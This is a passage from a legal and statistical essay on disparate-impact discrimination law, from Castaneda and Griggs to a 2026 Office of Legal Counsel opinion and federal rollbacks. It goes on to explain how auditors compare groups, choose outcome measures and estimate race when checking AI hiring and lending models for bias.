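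Defendants received a death sentence in 11% of the cases with white victims and 1% of those with Black victims. The rate was 22% for Black defendants with white victims, 8% for white defendants with white victims, 3% for white defendants with Black victims, and 1% when both were Black. These percentages could mislead if killings of white people more often involved circumstances that tend to lead to a death sentence, such as a robbery. The researchers therefore used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In a model that accounted for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

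The Court took this odds ratio of 4.3 to mean that defendants with white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death, which is roughly right only when death sentences are rare. Multiplying the odds by 4.3 raises a 1% chance of a death sentence to about 4%, and a 50% chance to 81%. The disparity was clearest in cases of middling severity, which Baldus thought included McCleskey's. In those cases, 34% of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 14% of those with Black victims.

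Powell, writing for five justices, assumed that the study was valid but held that McCleskey had to prove a discriminatory purpose in his own case. He distinguished death sentences from jury selection and employment for several reasons. A different jury decides each capital case and weighs innumerable details of the crime and the defendant, so little can be inferred about any one jury's purpose from a statewide figure. Jury commissioners and employers are fewer and weigh fewer factors. They can also explain their decisions, whereas a court cannot call jurors to testify about their motives, and Powell thought it wrong to make prosecutors defend their choices years later. In any case, he found a legitimate explanation in the record, because McCleskey had committed a murder for which Georgia law allowed death. Powell also considered discretion so central to criminal justice that he wanted "exceptionally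 clear proof" before inferring its abuse.

In dissent, Blackmun applied the three-part showing from Castaneda, found a prima facie case, and would have required Georgia to explain the disparity. The county's prosecutors had no guidelines on when to seek a death sentence, and the same kind of discretion had counted against the Hidalgo commissioners. Powell later told his biographer that McCleskey was the one case in which he would change his vote.

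Some of Powell's reasons would be weaker in a case about a screening model. One model scores every applicant, usually from a fixed set of inputs, so its selection rates describe a single decision process, and someone with access can rerun it to find out what drives the gap. In both respects it resembles the Hidalgo commission more than Georgia's juries. But Powell also required proof of a discriminatory purpose behind the particular decision. A model that learned from old files may have reproduced a pattern that nobody chose, so a claimant could lack evidence of anyone's motive even with excellent evidence of what the model does.

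### Griggs, Wards Cove and the 1991 Act

In disparate-impact law, a claimant does not need that evidence. Duke Power had confined Black employees at its North Carolina plant to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. It required a high-school diploma for the other departments, and on the day Title VII took effect in 1965 it added two aptitude tests. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In one set of results for a group of tests that included Duke Power's, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

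The lower courts in Griggs found that the company had not adopted these requirements to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but still ruled against the company, because the company had not shown that either requirement was related to job performance. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without a diploma.

A company might prove beyond doubt that a difference in experience explains the gap its screen produces. In Castaneda, proof of such a neutral cause would probably have rebutted the presumption by showing that ethnicity was not the reason. Under Griggs, the company still has to show that experience matters for the job.

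Eighteen years later, in Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), the Court made these claims much harder to win. Alaskan salmon canneries employed mostly nonwhite workers on the canning lines and mostly white workers in better-paid jobs. The Court held that this contrast did not make a prima facie case. It also required claimants to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity, and it gave the employer only a burden of production on the business justification. Congress overrode that last holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

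| Step | Who must act | What that party must show | Burden under Wards Cove | Burden under the 1991 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claimant | A particular practice causes the disparity | Persuasion | Persuasion |
| 2 | Employer | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Production only | Production and persuasion |
| 3 | Claimant | The employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative | Persuasion | Persuasion |

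If the employer fails at the second step, the claimant has already won. At the first step, the exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated might help a claimant challenge a model whose inputs interact.

Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", but one of the Act's stated purposes was to codify those concepts as the Court had used them in Griggs and other decisions before Wards Cove. The remedies are narrower than for intentional discrimination. A claimant who proves only disparate impact can get back pay and a court order changing the practice, but no compensatory or punitive damages.

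### The argument that disparity liability leads to quotas

The main constitutional objection is that a law against unjustified disparities pushes organisations to balance their decisions by race. The fullest official version is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion of 9 June. The Office, which advises the executive branch on the law from within the Justice Department, wrote it for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. Its argument has four premises:

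1. Almost every job requirement or hiring process produces a disparity for some protected group.
2. Employers who risk liability for disparities will adjust their decisions until the numbers balance.
3. A decision made in order to alter the racial balance is racial discrimination, even if the rule that results never mentions race.
4. The government may not pressure others to discriminate by race, any more than it may do so itself, unless the law passes strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

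It follows, on this view, that Congress cannot impose liability for disparities alone.

Justice Antonin Scalia made much the same argument in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had given written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. All ten people eligible for immediate promotion were white. The city discarded the results, saying it feared a disparate-impact suit, and 18 firefighters who had passed sued for disparate treatment.

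The Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. Justice Anthony Kennedy held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable. He wrote that a prima facie case fell far short of this standard because it required a significant disparity "and nothing more". He found that the exams were job related and that the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative. Kennedy did not decide whether Title VII's disparate-impact rules were constitutional. Scalia, concurring, thought the Court was only postponing that question, though he allowed that the rules might survive as an "evidentiary tool" for exposing intentional discrimination.

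Kennedy took up the concern about quotas in Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015). A Texas agency had awarded tax credits for low-income housing, and about 92% of the homes they supported in Dallas were in areas where white people were a minority. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but Kennedy warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. He therefore called for a "robust causality requirement" and gave defendants room to explain the valid interests behind their policies. On remand in 2016, the trial judge dismissed the claim because the housing group had not identified a particular policy that caused the disparity.

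The Court went further in Louisiana v. Callais (2026), a dispute over the state's congressional map. Congress had amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to reach certain discriminatory results, but the Court held that the section creates liability only where the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". Challengers must also offer another map that serves all the state's legitimate aims equally well. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, compared the new burden to having to prove intent. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to "update" Griggs in the same way.

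That step is less well supported than the Office suggests. Section 2 enforces a constitutional amendment against governments. Title VII, as it applies to private employers, rests mainly on Congress's power over interstate commerce, so Congress did not need to limit it to cases of probable intent. The objection therefore depends on the fourth premise, the ban on compelling discrimination.

### How strong the premises are

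With enough applicants, almost any test will show a gap that chance cannot explain between some pair of groups, but under the 1991 Act a disparity alone does not create liability. In Ricci, the gaps were large and the city did not want to defend its own exams, yet the Court still thought the city had no strong reason to expect to lose a disparate-impact suit.

The Office of Legal Counsel gives no figures on how often employers respond by balancing their numbers. Its main example is New Haven, which lost its case. An employer that copies New Haven now risks a disparate-treatment suit, and Congress has banned race-adjusted test scores since 1991. The Office also argues that white and male workers can bring disparate-impact claims, so a quota would invite lawsuits from them too. Still, it says, New Haven felt the pressure even though liability was unlikely. That seems fair, since the prospect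 of an expensive lawsuit can sway an employer who would probably win it. The Office counted between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for each type of study that the EEOC's guidelines accept as proof that a test is valid.

The third premise seems to me the weakest for anyone who builds a model, because it would make almost any effort to reduce a disparity suspect. The Office relies on a passage in Callais about race playing a role in government decisions, and on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case. Kennedy had allowed more of these efforts. In Ricci he wrote that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. In Inclusive Communities he allowed housing authorities to pursue racial integration by race-neutral means. On Kennedy's view, a developer could probably compare several models before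 release and choose one with a smaller disparity, but an employer could not throw out test scores afterwards because it disliked the racial result. On the Office's view, both choices look like discrimination.

Few lawyers would dispute that the government may not compel private discrimination, but they disagree about whether a duty to justify disparities amounts to compulsion. The answer depends on how hard the duty is to meet. A county could easily comply with Castaneda by drawing names at random, which would produce representative lists without anyone looking at ethnicity. An employer cannot pick forklift drivers at random, and if justifying its requirements is also too expensive, hiring to balance the numbers may become its cheapest option.

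A rule that only required a company to explain a disparity would put less pressure on it, since an honest explanation would end the matter. But some pressure would remain. In Wards Cove, the Court worried about the expense of defending a practice at all. In August 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (2026) went further, arguing that disparate-impact rules push organisations to consider race as soon as they check their outcomes for disparities. If a court accepted that argument, a mandatory bias audit could be challenged before anyone had to explain a disparity.

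### The Office's three limits

The Office of Legal Counsel says three limits are needed to save Title VII's disparate-impact provisions. It does not ask courts to strike them down.

It would first make business necessity easy to show. The employer would need only a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school diplomas would be "presumptively job-related". Duke Power's diploma rule and aptitude tests would both have had that presumption. The Office tries to reconcile this with Griggs by pointing to signs of intentional discrimination at the plant, including segregated jobs and the timing of the new tests. Those facts make the lower courts' finding of no discriminatory intent look generous to the company. But the Supreme Court accepted that finding and wrote that good intent would not save the requirements, so it is hard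 to read Griggs as a case about hidden motives.

The second limit is strict proof of causation. A claimant would have to identify the practice in her complaint, allege facts that plausibly show it caused the disparity, and later prove that it did. Much of this is already law, but it would seriously hinder someone who knows only that a screen passed 30% of one group and 18% of another.

Finally, the claimant would have to prove that another practice produces a smaller disparity and works equally well, with no greater cost or burden. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, she would lose. The Office calls evidence of such an alternative a prerequisite to *any* liability. The statute, however, lets a claimant win either because the employer fails to justify the practice or because it refuses an alternative, while the Office's version would require both.

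This last limit is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. An employer that switches to an equally good test because it has a smaller racial disparity has changed its practice to alter the racial balance. Under the Office's third premise, that is discrimination, yet refusing to switch would be evidence of discrimination too.

### How close this comes to Castaneda

The Office never cites Castaneda, but it describes the proper role of disparities in similar terms. It says disparate-impact law should serve as an "evidentiary" tool for finding practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It accepts that statistics can support an inference of intent and leaves claims like the one in Teamsters in place. Blackmun likewise treated a disparity as evidence of discriminatory purpose and allowed the State to rebut it with a neutral explanation.

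The two approaches differ most when the defendant offers no explanation. Texas lost because it did not explain the disparity. Under the Office's rule, the claimant has to rule out the innocent explanations, and the presumption that ordinary requirements are job related supplies one even if the employer offers none. In Jones v. Georgia, the Supreme Court rejected a state court's comparable presumption that officials did their duty.

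If the Office's test had applied in Hidalgo County, Partida probably would have lost, even with a gap of 29 standard deviations. Picking people whom the commissioners knew to be responsible is a plausible way to find grand jurors, so he would have had to prove that some other method, such as a random draw, produced equally good jurors at no extra cost.

Still, a rule modelled on Castaneda would avoid part of the Office's objection. The presumption is about intent, so an employer could rebut it with a convincing neutral cause and would not need to prove business necessity or change its numbers. The rule would therefore be less vulnerable to the quota argument than Title VII is, but also less useful against a model that learned a disparity from its training data, since it may be true that nobody intended the disparity, and that may be a complete answer.

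### What the opinion leaves in force

The 1991 Act stays in force unless Congress repeals it or the courts hold it unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) quotes labour economists and lawyers who advise employers to keep monitoring their tests, because the opinion does not bind courts or protect anyone from private suits and state enforcement. One lawyer said courts are unlikely to hear disputes over today's decisions until after President Trump leaves office, when a new administration may go back to the old policy. But employers may be checking less, as the economists said fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years.

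Several former Justice Department lawyers attacked the substance of the opinion. In JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, Regan Rush complains that it recognizes discrimination only when someone openly admits to it. She overstates this, because the Office would still let a court infer intent from circumstances. Stacey Young's objection that discriminatory outcomes do not always come from explicit hostility is more accurate. The Office's rule does little to help someone harmed by an arbitrary requirement that an employer adopted carelessly and can plausibly defend.

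Supporters expect the Supreme Court to settle the question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) predicts that the EEOC will sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact claims. Such a company might cite Title VII in its defense, which would put the constitutional question directly before a court.

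### The federal position in late 2026

The current policy dates from Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. It directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules, guidance and enforcement. According to a passage of the order that the Justice Department quotes, the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination. That claim is hard to reconcile with Ricci, or with what happened to the housing group in Texas. The order cannot change a statute, so its effect in each field depends on how much of the law comes from Congress rather than from agency rules.

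In employment, the statutory duty to justify a disparity remains in force, but the EEOC has stopped using disparate impact in its enforcement. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the main federal guidance on testing. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records.

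Another EEOC proposal could reduce the evidence available. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workers' sex and race by job category. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission voted two to one in July to propose ending the requirement, arguing in part that collecting the data may promote discrimination. The companies' reports help claimants and regulators decide where to investigate, but they can't explain a screening model because they don't include applicants' scores.

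The change in lending is further along. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The regulation had recognised an "effects test" based on Griggs since 1977, but it now states that the Act does not provide for one. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, quotes the new official interpretation, under which a neutral criterion counts as a proxy only if someone designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging a protected group. Postcode would therefore not count as a proxy if a credit model learned to rely on it without anyone intending that. The bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact when it supervised lenders, according to a summary by the law firm Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant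 Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Courts may not agree with the bureau's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to set the rule aside, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second challenge on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC notes that even if the rule survives, borrowers can bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws. Under the rule, lenders must still send notices when they refuse credit, but these explain one applicant's refusal and don't have to address a difference between groups.

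In housing cases, Inclusive Communities still binds the lower courts, whatever HUD decides. HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete its disparate-impact regulation and leave the standard to judges. It had not issued a final rule when it reopened comments in August. Deleting the regulation would remove a settled set of steps and burdens of proof, but claimants could still sue for disparate impact.

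People affected by federally funded programmes have fewer legal options. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in these programmes, but the Supreme Court reads the statute as covering only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies wrote the rules on disparate impact, and in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) the Court held that private people cannot sue to enforce them. So once an agency deletes its rule, nobody can bring a disparate-impact claim under that part of federal law. The Justice Department deleted its rule on 10 December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August,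 HUD proposed to do the same.

Some states intend to fill the gap. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. A company that uses one screening model nationwide could therefore have to justify a disparity to a state regulator or a private claimant even if no federal agency investigates it.

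## Choosing whom to compare and which outcome to count

A regulator investigating a screening model has to decide which people to compare and what counts as a good result for them. These decisions can settle the case before anyone runs a statistical test.

### The pool in Castaneda and Hazelwood

In Castaneda, the choice of comparison pool made little difference because the gap was so wide. In footnote 8, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether education explained the shortage of Mexican-Americans on the grand jury lists. The census reported schooling only for people aged 25 and over. In Hidalgo County, 55,949 residents that age had Spanish surnames, and 12,817 of them had no schooling. Of the other 24,100, only 388 had no schooling. Leaving out everyone without schooling leaves 66,844 people, 65% of them Mexican-American, compared with 79.1% of the whole population.

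If the commissioners had drawn 870 names at random from the smaller pool, they would have picked about 566 Mexican-Americans, with a standard deviation of about 14. They picked 339, so the gap falls from 29 standard deviations to about 16. Blackmun put the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at less than 1 in 10^50. He had also tried leaving out foreign-born residents, assuming in the State's favor that all of them had Spanish surnames. That lowered the Mexican-American share only to 76.1%.

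Blackmun was reluctant to rely on the 65% figure because it left out people aged 21 to 24, who could vote and may have had more schooling, and because no trial court had considered what "literacy" meant. His caution did not affect the result, since every version of the pool led to the same conclusion.

Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), in which the answer did depend on the pool. The federal government had accused a suburban school district near St. Louis, Missouri, of deliberately keeping out Black teachers. The trial judge compared the district's teachers with its pupils. Just over 2% of the pupils were Black, as were 1.4% of the teachers in 1972–73 and 1.8% a year later, so the judge saw nothing suspicious. The appeals court compared the district's teachers with all those in the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county,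 15.4% of whom were Black, and ruled for the government. The district wanted to count only the county's teachers, 5.7% of whom were Black, arguing that the city's schools distorted the comparison because they tried to keep a teaching staff that was half Black.

Justice Stewart rejected the comparison with pupils because the relevant pool was the qualified teachers in the area. He then applied the calculation from Castaneda to the teachers the district had hired since March 1972, when Title VII began to cover public employers.

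| School year | Teachers hired | Black teachers hired | Expected if pool is 15.4% Black | Gap in standard deviations | Expected if pool is 5.7% Black | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | 282 | 10 | 43 | More than 5 | 16 | Less than 2 |
| 1973–74 | 123 | 5 | 19 | More than 3 | 7 | Less than 1 |
| Both | 405 | 15 | 62 | More than 6 | 23 | Less than 2 |

Stewart wrote that gross statistical disparities "alone may in a proper case constitute prima facie proof", but left open whether this was a proper case. The government also had evidence that school principals hired with almost no guidance and gave weight to qualities such as "poise" and "voice". The Court sent the case back to the trial judge to choose the labour market for comparison, and the judge might settle on a figure between 5.7% and 15.4%. The choice would depend on facts such as how many teachers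 the city's policy had diverted from Hazelwood and how many Black teachers in the city would have preferred to work in the suburbs.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the government had already proved its case. A third of the district's new teachers had lived in the city when the district hired them, so he considered the city obviously part of the market. He guessed that fair hiring would have produced 30 or 40 Black teachers, and noted that the shortfall roughly matched the 16 Black applicants whom the appeals court had found to be victims of discrimination. He added that even with the 5.7% pool, the district had hired 15 Black teachers when 23 were expected, a gap that might be too small to prove discrimination but did not disprove it.

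The result also depended on which teachers were counted. Stewart ran the calculation on the district's whole staff, and even with the 5.7% pool, the gap was more than six standard deviations in 1972–73 and more than five the next year. In 1972–73, the district had 16 Black teachers out of 1,107, compared with an expected number of about 63. But the district had hired many of those teachers before Title VII applied to it. Similarly, an employer's current workforce is a poor guide to a screening model installed last spring, so an auditor should count the decisions the model helped to make.

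### Applicants, qualified applicants and people who never applied

In a footnote in Hazelwood, Stewart explained that comparing the company's drivers with the general population made sense in Teamsters because many people can drive a truck or learn to. For a job that requires special qualifications, he thought such a comparison might prove little. He considered data on actual applicants "very relevant", but the two sides disagreed about whether the record showed how many applicants were Black.

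A developer or deployer can usually list everyone a model scored, so all applicants are the obvious starting pool for a bias audit. Comparing them also isolates the screen from the rest of the hiring process, which a Title VII claimant normally has to do. But this comparison leaves out people who never applied. Hazelwood's recruiters had visited mostly white colleges and had not seriously recruited at either of Missouri's two mostly Black four-year colleges. An employer that recruits this way could treat every applicant equally and still hire very few Black teachers.

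Software can now narrow the pool in the same way, by determining who sees an advert. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 US enforcement actions. In one, the Justice Department alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing adverts discriminated by race, ethnicity and sex. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to reduce the differences between the people eligible to see an advert and the people who saw it. The comparison pool was therefore the eligible audience, most of whom had not applied for anything. In another case, the group Real Women in Trucking alleged that Meta targeted job adverts by gender and age. An auditor who looked only at an employer's applicants would miss a gap in who saw the adverts. But if the auditor compared the people who passed a screen with the whole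 local population, the gap would reflect the advertising, the pay and the employer's reputation as well as the model.

Restricting the pool to qualified applicants can hide a disparity, even though it seems fairer to developers, because the result depends on how "qualified" is defined. Suppose a model passes everyone with an experience score above 60, and the developer uses the same cutoff to define a qualified applicant. Every qualified applicant in both groups passes, so the impact ratio is 1.00 whatever the model measures. Few developers would define the term this way, but comparing only applicants with similar values on the model's inputs can have much the same effect. If a model rejects everyone from certain postcodes, a comparison within each postcode shows no gap between the groups.

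Chien and colleagues describe two cases that show how much depends on this choice. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after complaints of sex discrimination and found no violation. For each person who complained, the bank could point to factors such as credit score, income and missed payments. In Massachusetts, rental applicants sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, partly because it used credit scores. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants and people with housing vouchers were more likely to have poor credit histories, and that a voucher guaranteed the rent anyway. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its screening. The New York regulator treated credit scores as an explanation, while the Massachusetts applicants wanted SafeRent to justify using them. If an auditor had compared only applicants with similar credit scores, much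 of the disparity alleged in the lawsuit would have disappeared.

Footnote 8 of Castaneda suggests a way to avoid the circularity. The Court would not assume that the commissioners had screened for literacy when the judge tested it only later. A similar rule for AI systems would let a qualification narrow the pool only if someone set it independently of the model and the employer applied it before the model scored anyone, as with a legally required forklift licence. Any factor the model itself weighs would then be part of what the developer or deployer must explain. No US statute adopts this rule for AI, and under Griggs an employer may have to justify even a requirement set independently of the model if the employer chose it.

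### Combining results from several employers

A developer that sells one model to many employers can combine their results into a larger sample, as New York City allows. That sample can be very large for a hiring platform like Workday's, which more than 10,000 businesses use, according to Chien and colleagues. But combined figures can show a gap that doesn't exist at any individual employer.

Suppose employer A selects half of the applicants in each group, while employer B selects a tenth. Most members of group 1 apply to A, and most members of group 2 apply to B.

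| | Group 1: selected / applied | Rate | Group 2: selected / applied | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 / 800 | 50% | 100 / 200 | 50% |
| Employer B | 20 / 200 | 10% | 80 / 800 | 10% |
| Combined | 420 / 1,000 | 42% | 180 / 1,000 | 18% |

Neither employer shows a gap, but the combined impact ratio is 0.43, entirely because of where people applied. Combining the figures can even reverse which group does better. If A selected 55% of group 2 and B selected 12%, group 2 would do better than group 1 at both employers, yet its combined rate would be only 20.6%, against 42% for group 1. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a pattern in combined data weakens, disappears or reverses once the data are split into parts.

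Combining data from different employers can also hide gaps. Suppose employer C selects 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and employer D does the reverse. If 500 people from each group apply to each employer, both groups have a combined selection rate of 30%. A developer could publish an impact ratio of 1 even though employer C selected group 2 applicants at half the rate of group 1 applicants.

An auditor can use all the data without mixing the employers together by working out an expected number for each employer and adding them up. In the table, A selects half of all its applicants, so the auditor would expect it to select about 100 of the 200 from group 2. B selects a tenth, so the auditor would expect about 80 of its 800. The expected total for group 2 is 180, exactly the number selected, so the apparent gap disappears. For C and D, the auditor would also need to look at each employer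 separately, because the shortfall at one cancels the surplus at the other in the total.

But splitting the data isn't always right. Duke Power had confined its Black employees to the labour department, so the other departments had no Black workers to compare with white ones. If a recruitment platform steers group 2 towards employer B, comparing applicants only within each employer would hide the steering too. The right way to split the data depends on the alleged practice. One employer's applicants are the natural pool for a claim about that employer's cut-off, but a claim that a platform steers people needs a pool of everyone it could have sent to the better employer.

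### Selection rates, errors and accuracy

Even with the pool fixed, an auditor can count different outcomes. Calculating a selection rate only requires knowing who passed. Calculating error rates also requires knowing who was suitable, because they measure the share of applicants who could do the job that the screen rejected and the share of those who couldn't that it passed. A developer may prefer to check whether people with the same score turn out equally well in both groups.

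These measures conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who are actually suitable. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, with 50 suitable in group 1 and 20 suitable in group 2. The screen gives only two scores, pass and fail. The table compares its results for group 1 with three possible sets of results for group 2.

| Results | Suitable people who pass | Unsuitable people who pass | Selection rate | Share of suitable people who pass | Share of unsuitable people who pass | Share of passes that are suitable |
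|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group 2, same error rates | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group 2, same accuracy among passes | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Group 2, same selection rate | 20 of 20 | 30 of 80 | 50% | 100% | 37.5% | 40% |

If the screen has the same error rates for both groups, group 2's impact ratio is 0.64, and its members who pass are less likely to be suitable than those who pass from group 1. Making a pass equally reliable for both groups lowers the ratio to 0.40. If both groups are selected at the same rate, most of the people who pass from group 2 are unsuitable, even if the screen finds every suitable person in that group.

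The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, *t* the share of its suitable members who pass, and *f* the share of its unsuitable members who pass. The odds that someone who passes is suitable are:

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *t* / *f*

Suppose 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 are suitable, and a screen has the same error rates for both groups, with suitable people four times as likely to pass as unsuitable people. The odds that a selected person is suitable are then 4 to 1 (80%) in group 1 and 1 to 1 (50%) in group 2. With equal error rates, these percentages can match only if the groups have the same share of suitable people or the screen passes no unsuitable people. Selection rates would differ too, since even a perfect screen would select 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. When the groups' shares of suitable people differ, equal error rates produce equal selection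 rates only if suitable and unsuitable people pass equally often, which would make the screen no better than choosing at random.

Much of the argument over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, came from this conflict. Angwin and colleagues, journalists at ProPublica, had compared error rates among defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which made the tool, defended it by citing its accuracy among people with similar scores. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) write that critics consider error rates misleading unless one accounts for how often each group reoffends, and that these critics also worry about tools failing to identify people who will reoffend.

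Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that nobody knows the true base rates, because no reliable records show who commits crimes. Arrest records are available, but policing affects who gets arrested. The two also conclude from a causal analysis that race itself raises COMPAS scores, and that correcting for bias need not make predictions worse at what matters. Their point about arrests weakens an explanation that assumes the recorded base rates are accurate, but it doesn't remove the mathematical conflict.

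The same problem arises in hiring. In the example, if supervisors had underrated 30 capable members of group 2, the true number of suitable people in that group would be 50, as in group 1. The developer would then be using the supervisors' mistakes to explain the screen's results. The employer also usually doesn't see rejected applicants do the job, so it cannot tell how many it wrongly rejected.

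For a rule that shifts a burden to the developer, each measure would set a different trigger:

- **Selection rates** would make the developer explain a gap even if the screen were perfect, though it might have a very good explanation.
- **Error rates** would spare a perfect screen, but a claimant would need to know who was suitable, including among the people the employer turned away.
- **Accuracy at a given score** would leave the third row of the table unchallenged, although group 1 passes two and a half times as often as group 2.

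The rule would have to name a measure in advance, because otherwise each developer could pick one that its model satisfied. In Castaneda, Partida only had to count the people the county had summoned, and the State had to bring evidence about their qualifications. Under a comparable rule for hiring models, a gap in selection rates would require the developer to respond, and the developer could then present evidence about error rates and accuracy. The drawback is that developers would have to explain some gaps that reflect real differences in qualifications, but claimants would not have to prove facts that only developers can investigate.

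Selection rates don't suit every system. According to Chien and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition was especially likely to misidentify Black, Latino, Asian and female customers as shoplifters. Over five days, the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single stored image. The harm there comes from false matches, so an auditor should count those. In another case, Black policyholders alleged that State Farm's software subjected their claims to more scrutiny. An auditor who counted only the claims State Farm eventually paid might miss the extra scrutiny.

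### Where the group labels come from

All of these comparisons require knowing which group each person belongs to. In Castaneda, much of that information came from names. The census identified Spanish surnames from a list of 8,000 compiled by the Immigration and Naturalization Service, and also counted people from Spanish-speaking families. Partida classified the people on the grand jury lists by surname alone. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals objected that this missed Mexican-American women married to men with Anglo-American surnames.

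The objection was sound, but such errors were too small to change the result. Of the 870 people summoned, 531 did not have Spanish surnames. About 313 of those 531, or 59%, would have had to be Mexican-American to bring the Mexican-American total within three standard deviations of the expected number. In a case with a smaller gap, a few dozen errors could matter.

Employers today can ask applicants to state their race and sex, but applicants may decline. In other fields, companies often have no such records. In 2007, Allstate settled a case over allegations that its credit scoring raised premiums for minority customers. It did not keep information on customers' race, so nobody could use such records to notify the people the settlement might cover. Mortgages are an exception because federal law requires lenders to report data on them. Applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023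 cited government research based on those reports.

If nobody has recorded people's race, an auditor can estimate it, often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to B. The odds that the applicant belongs to B are then 1.5 to 1. If members of B are three times as likely as members of A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. The auditor can assign the applicant to B or, better, count the applicant as 82% B and 18% A. Meta's settlement specified BISG for estimating race and ethnicity when checking who saw its housing adverts.

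Random mistakes in these labels make a gap look smaller. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, with the earlier pass rates of 30% for group A and 18% for group B, and the auditor mislabels a fifth of each group at random. The people labelled A then include 800 from A and 200 from B, and 27.6% of them pass. Of those labelled B, 20.4% pass. The impact ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.74, although the screen's decisions have not changed.

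The mistakes may not be random, though, especially if the model uses postcodes. Suppose half of group B lives in neighbourhoods where the screen passes 10% of the group's applicants, and the other half lives where it passes 26%. If the auditor recognises only the first half as B and labels everyone else A, the measured rates are 10% for B and 28.7% for A, and the ratio falls to 0.35. An auditor could check for this by comparing the estimates with a sample of people who have stated their own race. Without this check, developers and claimants would have equally good reason to doubt results that go against them.

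### The proposal to end employer reports

In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending workforce reports, a change that would leave US employers and regulators with less demographic information. About 110,000 private employers file the main report, the EEO-1, which covers ten broad job categories. The proposal would also end similar reports from unions, state and local governments and school districts.

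The EEOC argues that collecting the figures from every employer, without any allegation of discrimination, may violate the Constitution because the government is making employers classify people by race. It also raises the familiar concern about quotas and warns that an employer with balanced numbers may wrongly believe it has complied with the law. Employers C and D show that this warning is justified, but it applies to any summary statistic, and the usual remedy is more detailed data.

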